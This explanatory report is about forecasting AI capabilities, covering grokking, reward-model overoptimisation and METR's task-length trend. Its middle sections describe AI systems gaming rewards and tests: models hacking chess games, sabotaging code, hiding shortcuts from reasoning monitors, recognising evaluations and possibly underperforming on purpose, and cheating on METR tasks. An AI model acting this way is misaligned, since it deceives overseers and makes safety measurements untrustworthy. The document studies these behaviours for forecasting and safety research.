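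An explanation devised after an ability appears can still lead to new predictions. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argued that a network learns a general method more slowly than it memorises, but that the general method achieves the same result with smaller parameters, which weight decay favours. Memorisation needs larger parameters as the number of examples grows, while the general method doesn't, so they predicted a critical amount of data at which the two are equally efficient.

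"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" derived four predictions from its explanation and confirmed all of them. One was that a network that had learned the general method could go back to memorising, causing its test accuracy to collapse. Another was that a network could generalise late and only partly. Nobody had reported either behaviour before, so the results are good evidence that the explanation is right, at least for small networks.

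Timing is harder to predict, but *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in a simplified model, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the text length, so doubling the length quadruples the time.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. This quantity rose before the jump in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked on a language task. But the warning came about 900 steps ahead in the fastest runs and 112,000 steps ahead in the slowest, so it shows that a jump is likely but not when it will happen. The paper's curve for these lead times explains 99% of their variation, but for runs longer than about 39,000 steps, it predicts a lead longer than the whole run.

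*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when abilities will appear in individual training runs, and reports error margins and a false-alarm rate. It criticises some earlier work on warning signals for reporting neither. One of its own signals failed in a confirmation test.

Some of the uncertainty may remain even when researchers know the mechanism. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appeared abruptly once a model had learned where to direct its attention. When the researchers copied the learned attention patterns into an earlier version of the same model, that version gained the ability sooner than it otherwise would have. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and more often. But the timing varied with the random seed, so a forecaster could give only probabilities for a single run, as with Zhao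 and colleagues' models.

The tests of fine-tuning and hints were also mostly retrospective, since the larger models already existed and the researchers only set their scores aside. That is a fair way to check a method, but it makes choosing a task easy, because everyone already knew that larger models could do maths word problems.

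## Behaviour that changes once a model can exploit its reward or recognise a test

New abilities can also change how a model behaves when people measure it. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model according to a proxy, such as a supervisor's rating or an automatic check of its answers. A weak model usually has to do the task to earn a high reward, but a stronger one may find a way to earn it without doing the task. This is reward hacking, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines as gaining high reward by exploiting a misspecified reward. In one of its hypothetical examples, a model rewarded for scientific findings falsifies its data. A weaker model might have a clean record only because it couldn't fake data convincingly, in which case the record is poor evidence of how its successor will behave.

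### When deception pays

Steinhardt worked through a simple example in 2023. A supervisor rates a model's answers from 1 to 7. A typical good answer gets 6. A deceptive answer gets 6.5 if the supervisor doesn't notice the deception and 1 if they do. By deception, Steinhardt meant fooling the supervisor instead of doing the task because that earns at least as much reward, whatever the model intends. If a deceptive answer goes unnoticed with probability p, its expected rating is

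6.5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 5.5p

The expected rating from deceiving is more than 6 when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. It is 5.95 at 90% and 6.06 at 92%. A model that always gives the answer with the higher expected rating would therefore never deceive at 90% and always deceive at 92%. Someone who tested a series of models with success rates of 50%, 70% and 90% would find no deception and would probably forecast none in the next model.

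The real jump would be less sharp, because supervisors are easier to fool on some questions than on others. The model would deceive only on questions where its chance of success is above 91%, and the number of such questions would grow as it improved. The table below assumes that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), are normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 1.

| Chance of success on the median question | Deceptive answers if all questions are alike | Deceptive answers if questions vary | Deceptive answers the supervisor catches, as a share of all answers, if questions vary |
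|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0% | 18% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 0% | 46% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 100% | 74% | 3.0% |
| 99% | 100% | 99% | 1.5% |

If questions vary, deception rises smoothly, and a forecaster who could measure it could extend the curve. But the supervisor sees only the deceptive answers it catches, shown in the last column, and the model deceives only where its chance of getting caught is below one in eleven. Between the last two rows, the number of deceptive answers caught halves, while the true share of deceptive answers rises from 74% to 99%. The curve therefore helps only if somebody checks a sample of answers more carefully than the supervisor does.

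The threshold also depends on the reward for honest work. If a task is too hard for the model and an honest attempt would get a reward of only 2, deception has the higher expected reward once p exceeds 1/5.5, or about 18%. Good behaviour on tasks a model can do is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when a task is too hard for it.

The example is idealised, because real models have no exact estimate of their odds and training can only reinforce behaviour that a model sometimes produces. But it shows that a fixed rule and gradually improving skill can together produce both a perfect record and a sudden change.

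### Sudden shifts in simulated agents

A year earlier, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had looked for such changes in experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulators, covering road traffic, COVID response, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulator, they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, making nine proxies in all. They trained agents of different sizes on the proxies and scored them on the true reward.

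With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents got larger. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively.

The clearest case involves cars joining a motorway. The true reward favoured a short average journey time, while the proxy measured average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the cars before they could merge. Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it joins, all 20 travel at 90 km/h. If it stays put, it never arrives, but the other 19 travel at 100 km/h, which raises the average over all 20 to 95 km/h.

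A forecaster who had checked the proxy rewards against past data would have accepted most of them. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of an agent, both early and late in training. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some where the agents later hacked the reward. It was lower in the trained agents, but still high.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the change without the true reward, by comparing each agent's actions with those of a small, trusted agent. Each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. They concluded that trend extrapolation alone is not enough to make AI safe, and recommended also studying networks' internal workings.

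That conclusion holds, but the experiments can't show how common sudden shifts are. The researchers chose the flaws themselves, three of the four shifts came from the traffic simulator, and the networks were tiny by today's standards. With the insulin proxy, the true reward fell without a sudden shift. On Riverraid, the researchers rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents generally earned higher game scores too.

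### Smooth curves for over-optimised reward models

In the same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI found reward hacking that followed a smooth curve. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which predict human ratings. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements of pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and measured how the gold reward changed.

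They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers, and the one with the highest predicted rating wins. In reinforcement learning, the predicted rating serves as the reward in training. The gain in gold reward, R, followed a different formula in each case:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are fitted constants. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n, the number of answers sampled.

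The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the gain is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. This peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

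The predicted rating keeps rising throughout the table, so a developer who watched only that would see no reason to stop. But dividing the formula by d gives R/d = α − βd, a straight line, so in principle two measurements of the gold reward while it is still rising are enough to locate its peak. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it in an experiment with up to 60,000, and it predicted the result well.

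A forecaster can sometimes predict a reversal before it happens, given the right curve and some access to the target. That access is hard to get in practice. Gao and colleagues could measure the gold reward as often as they liked, but a developer who relies on human ratings has only a limited number of them, and the raters can be wrong.

Gao and colleagues' experiment also differs from Pan and colleagues' in that it mostly varies how far developers optimise a given model, rather than how capable the model is. When Gao and colleagues compared two language models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. But they tested only those two sizes, and both models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warned that their laws might break down once models could do that, and advised caution in extrapolating them.

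*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data. If K is the KL divergence a developer allows and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

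√(min(ln M, K))

Pushing K much beyond ln M therefore risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles ln M, from 6.9 to 13.8, and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Like the 2022 formulas, it describes a model that selects among answers using imperfect information about their quality, not one that interferes with the ratings.

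### Reward hacking in language models

Language models have since become capable enough to interfere with their own tests. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they can't beat. OpenAI's o1-preview attempted to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs. The later o3 hacked it in 88% of its runs and never won fairly, so its win rate measured only its hacking, not its chess skill.

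This fits the threshold example. An honest attempt at an impossible task earns no reward, so even a small chance of cheating successfully is worth taking. But two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and measuring attempted hacks isn't quite the same as measuring completed ones.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that learning to hack rewards can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be hacked. The model learned to hack, and it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as reasoning about harmful goals and trying to sabotage code. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

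A forecaster who saw this model behave well in chat tests and expected it to behave well as an agent too would therefore have been wrong. The result doesn't show that hacking always leads to wider misbehaviour. The researchers chose tasks that were easy to hack, and the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training instructions presented hacking as acceptable, even though the model still hacked. However, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), recent evidence suggests that reward hacking generalises widely.

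### Google's misapplied penalty

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to look for hacking. The number of hacks it mentions there is a proxy for the number it carries out. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that broke this link because a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well.

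Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase applies to the hacks themselves, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of which the model didn't mention, there would be 126 at the end, with 46 unmentioned. The number of unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled. Someone who counted hacking-related words would have seen their use fall steeply and concluded that the problem was nearly under control.

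In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the other run. The evidence is limited to a small run that was not part of any production model, but the mechanism is a simple case of Goodhart's law applied to a safety measure. A model penalised for what it writes about its shortcuts can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them.

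Cheng adds the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had unusually strong control over what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for that ability didn't exist yet. A trend in what models write about their hacks is reliable only if models can't, or don't, control what they write.

### What recognising a test does to a trend

Safety scores can improve quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

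A fall that large almost certainly reflects a real change in how the model behaves on the test, but it is less clear how the model will behave outside it. The limited number of trials alone leaves some doubt about a score of zero. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 3,000 incidents in 100,000 uses.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a more serious problem for a trend. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r in real use, recognises a share a of the tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Its measured rate is then

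r × (1 − a)

Here are three invented generations of a model:

| Generation | Misbehaviour in real use | Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 12% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 15% | 90% | 1.5% |

In the test results, the problem appears to have shrunk to less than a fifth of its original size, when it has actually grown by half. If every generation had recognised 20% of the tests, the measured rates would have been 8%, 9.6% and 12%, which are too low but rise in the right proportion. So the measured trend is reliable if test awareness stays constant but not if it rises, as it is likely to do when models get better at understanding their situation.

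In theory, testers could correct for this by dividing the measured rate by 1 − a. But when a is close to 1, which is when the correction matters most, a small error in a changes the result a lot. For the third generation, an estimate of 90% for a gives the right answer of 15%, while an estimate of 95% gives 30%. Testers also can't observe a directly. They can count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

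The test scores of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested.

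Part of the improvement in the workplace tasks could therefore come from the model recognising the simulations, though the improvement could also be entirely real. Awareness clearly didn't make the model look good on every test, since in two of them the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

Recognising a test can also bias a score in the other direction. A model that recognises an artificial scenario might treat it as a game and do things it would never do to real people. In tests of dangerous abilities, a model could deliberately do badly, making an ability seem to arrive later than it did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers this possibility in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

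More realistic tests should help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. If the simulated tasks look like ordinary work, a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Researchers can also compare the forecast with the model's behaviour after release, which they can't do with an artificial scenario.

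### How Steinhardt's predictions have fared

In 2023, Steinhardt gave a probability of more than 50% that two new abilities, deception and optimisation, would lead to reward hacking in future models. Optimisation here means choosing from a wide range of actions according to their long-term consequences. Steinhardt based the prediction on the two principles for guessing which abilities will appear, not on a fitted curve.

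The prediction about reward hacking has come true. Capable language models hack their rewards in experiments and in training, and o3 did so in most of its chess games. Models can also plan further ahead now. GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use with tasks that take it about 40 minutes each. Steinhardt expected models to learn planning partly from text written by people with plans, but developers now also train them directly on long tasks, so it's hard to know how much of the skill came from the text.

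The prediction about deception has partly come true. The unmentioned hacks in Google's run fit Steinhardt's definition fairly well, since the model got a better reward by leaving something out. The possibility that a penalty for detected misbehaviour teaches concealment fits it fairly well too. But the misapplied penalty made concealment more likely, and the figures don't show that the model was working out how to fool a supervisor.

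Steinhardt's suggestion that deception might emerge suddenly remains unconfirmed. Google's published figures compare the beginning and end of one run, and the chess experiment compares two models, so neither is enough to tell a sudden jump from a steady rise. A proper test would need a series of models, with separate measurements of how often each one could fool its supervisor and how often it tried.

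## The task-length trend and what happened when its test ran out

Few measurements in AI cover enough models to show a trend over several years, because most tests saturate too soon. METR got around this by recording how long each task takes a human expert, then measuring how long a task a model can complete, which is called the model's time horizon. Forecasters rely heavily on the growth of time horizons, for instance to predict when AI will automate AI research. In 2026, models began to saturate METR's tasks too.

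### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human time, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
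2. A model attempts each task several times, working as an agent with tools. An automatic check marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve passes through 50%.
5. METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, which means exponential growth. The slope gives the doubling time.

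In a technical note on its modelling choices, METR gives a formula for the curve in step 3, which is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives these predictions:

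| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The curve is shallow, so someone who needs an 80% success rate can only give this model tasks up to a tenth as long as its headline figure.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. METR's human testers also don't know the project beforehand, so they resemble new hires more than experienced staff. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do what a company's regular programmer does in a day.

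The 50% is also an average over quite different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with those.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR estimated in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and repeated the analysis (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*). It published another update in November 2026, which put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, according to a report by The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

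| Tasks | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suite | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| First suite | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 suite | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 suite | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 suite | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 suite | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

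The often-quoted fall in doubling time from seven months to four in the January revision combines the effects of starting the trend line later and changing the tasks. For all models since 2019, METR got 196 days with both the old and new task suites, though it reused the old estimates for the oldest models, which it hadn't retested. For models since 2023 alone, the doubling time was 165 days with the old suite and 131 days (4.3 months) with the new one. Each change therefore accounts for about half of the drop from 196 days to 131.

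The new tasks made the line steeper because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Some of the measured acceleration therefore reflects a change in the test.

Some of the acceleration is probably real. In August 2025, before the revision, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, which developers were scaling up quickly from a small base. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending, because it could then no longer grow much faster than the total.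 The November estimate shows no such slowdown yet.

The choice of doubling time makes a large difference within a year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Thirteen months of growth from there gives the following horizons for the end of 2026:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 13 months | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.9 | 18 hours |
| 4.3 months | 3.0 | 41 hours |
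| 3.6 months | 3.6 | 61 hours |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, that interval grows to 23 to 99 hours. So even a forecaster who knew the growth rate exactly couldn't have predicted the horizon to within a factor of four.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, published her predictions for the year. Her median for the longest 50% horizon by the end of December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because recent growth might have been faster. Two weeks later METR published the 4.3-month doubling time, which would have put the horizon at the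 top of her range.

By 5 March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally, since the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the suite contained 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months.

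Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. A 12-hour horizon that doubled every 4.3 months would reach only 60 hours in ten months, so reaching 100 required faster growth or a true starting point well above 12. In November METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, according to Faisal. If that means 40 hours, it is close to Cotra's original 80th percentile and well short of her new guess, although METR was using different tasks by then.

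In the same post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also doubted that task length would keep its meaning as tasks grew longer, because longer tasks are easier to divide among people. Several people can't share the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on everything before it. Writing a simple browser game takes about eight hours and is somewhat easier to divide, but the parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project splits fairly well, and a project that takes several person-years nearly always consists of smaller pieces that different people work on at once.

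METR tries to exclude tasks that divide easily, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But if most very long projects are collections of shorter tasks, few genuine thousand-hour tasks exist, and a model that can do all the pieces can do the whole project.

Suppose a project takes one person 1,000 hours and splits into 25 pieces of 40 hours each. A model that succeeds at each piece half the time has about a one in 34 million chance of getting all 25 right on the first attempt. To reach 50% on the whole project, it would need a success rate of about 97% per piece. But if it can tell when a piece has failed and try again, and its failures are due to chance, it needs only about two attempts per piece. Its horizon could then jump from 40 hours to 1,000 because it got better at checking its work, even if it got no better at the work itself. Precise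 specifications make checking easier, which may be why agents did so well on the browser and the compiler.

Cotra expects dividing up long projects to work only partly. She suggests that splitting a six-month project into pieces that people can do without understanding the whole might take two months. A colleague of hers proposed measuring tasks by how long a large team would need, rather than one person. The two measures hardly differ for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but the gap could grow quickly for longer ones. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, the horizon measured in one person's hours should begin to grow faster than exponentially.

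### Running out of long tasks

After the January revision, METR's suite contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the other 26. No task was longer than 30 hours. On 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

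To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies near or beyond the end of the data, and the estimate depends on the slope of the fitted curve, which in turn depends on the easy tasks. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the curve flatter, so removing them made it steeper and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

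Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of growth at one doubling every 4.3 months. A forecaster with only that model's result couldn't tell whether AI was a year ahead of the trend or behind it.

The same thing has happened with other tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different set of questions to measure what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The paper reports that the model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks in the set. The resulting time horizon estimate is 7.2 hours, with an interval that starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit.

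### How much the modelling matters

As the tasks ran out, choices that had once hardly mattered began to affect the results. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried several other reasonable changes on Opus 4.6:

| Change | Effect on the 12-hour estimate |
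|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 40% lower |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 25–40% lower |

All of these changes are downward. One reason is that METR's estimates of task length are noisy. METR calculated that 80% of them lie within a factor of four of the true length, so the longest tasks in the suite are likely to include many whose length it overestimated. The same selection effect makes a record score overstate a model's ability.

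*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the other direction. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Those who gave up would presumably have needed longer, so this average makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time is much more robust. It changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, even though a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task is twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, which moves the whole line up without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 would shift a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon by only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 4.3-month rate.

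An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects METR may have given harder tasks to stronger testers, but couldn't check this without more data. If it did, METR has underestimated how long the long tasks take by more than it has for the short ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Fithian questions whether each doubling of task length represents an equal improvement. Fithian used METR's 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do most 30-minute tasks, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes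 a much larger one, although both are tenfold increases.

This could explain some of the fast growth since 2023. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour, so models crossed the flat stretch between those two releases. But it can't explain the later growth from 60 minutes to the 320 that Opus 4.5 reached nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, on the part of the scale where longer tasks are harder.

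### Exponential, S-shaped or faster

METR's original paper compared an exponential trend with a straight line and a hyperbola, and the exponential fitted much better. One preprint read the trend as an S-curve, in which growth eventually slows and the horizon levels off. METR objects that it has seen no sign of slowing and that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where the horizon levels off.

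METR's objection is correct, but it applies to the exponential too, because data that can't locate a ceiling can't rule one out either. Every curve in the table below starts at five hours, with an initial doubling time of 4.3 months or very close to it. In the last row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Shape | After 13 months | After 26 months |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | 30 hours | 77 hours |
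| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 39 hours | 243 hours |
| Exponential | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| Faster than exponential | 52 hours | About 2,100 hours |

After 13 months, all four predictions would fall well within the interval METR gave for Opus 4.6. After 26 months, the highest prediction is 27 times the lowest. A good fit to past horizons therefore supports a forecast for the next year much better than one for the year after.

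The 2026 results count against an early ceiling, since time horizons kept doubling at least as fast as before, but they don't rule out a ceiling of 1,000 hours. The best argument for faster growth also comes from outside the data. Cotra expects faster growth because long projects can be divided into shorter ones, but this would matter only at task lengths that METR could hardly measure when she wrote.

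### A score that depends on how cheating counts

METR checks its runs for reward hacking, first automatically and then by hand. These checks made little difference to the chart until June 2026. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

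The gap between those figures is about four and a half doublings, or 20 months of growth at the 4.3-month rate. It is this large partly because the task suite is saturated. If cheating raises the success rate on the longest tasks, the success curve barely drops across the suite's range of task lengths, and it reaches 50% only at lengths far beyond the longest task.

Counting cheating as failure is the more sensible rule, since the test is meant to measure whether a model can do the work. This rule can still underestimate a model's ability, because the model may cheat on a task it could have done honestly. If each generation of models cheats more than the last, this strict score will understate the growth in ability, and a lenient score that counts cheating as success will overstate it. Both scores are useful to a forecaster, along with how often the model cheated.

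Models can also do better on tasks they have seen before. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over 7. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had always failed.

METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the tasks, and Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them. The model is also unusually good at optimisation, which several of these tasks involve. METR's explanation, that a few tasks happened to suit the model, is therefore plausible. But it means a handful of tasks accounted for almost five of the 12 hours.

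### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, presents evidence on abilities that matter for automating AI research. Its full title also mentions the growing difficulty of measuring progress. The new test suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than the old one. On tasks with a clear right answer, the exponential trend continued.

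The longer tasks extend the test's range, but they also make it more dependent on estimated human times. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This is understandable, because paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task is slow and expensive. But the upper part of the chart increasingly compares models with METR's opinion of how long people would take. If METR's researchers consistently misjudge very long tasks, the error will grow with task length and bend the trend.

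The open-ended tasks gave weaker results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

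These abilities are also improving. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But two rough grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR has only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

A plausible cause of the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its study of acceleration. Progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It had not sped up in the same way on a fourth measure, where the models had no access to outside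 tools, though Epoch AI had too little early data to be sure.

If this explanation is right, METR's chart shows how fast AI improves at work that developers can easily train it on. This matters for forecasts of automated AI research, because research also involves work that is harder to train AI on. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. He said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

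### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Besides replacing the tasks, researchers can respond to saturation by connecting many benchmarks, so that a new one can take over when an old one becomes too easy. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this by placing models on a single capability scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the approach.

The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a number s for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is then

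score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here is an invented example with s = 1:

| Model | Score on benchmark A | Score on benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Old (C = 0) | 50% | 5% |
| Middle (C = 2) | 88% | 27% |
| New (C = 4) | 98% | 73% |

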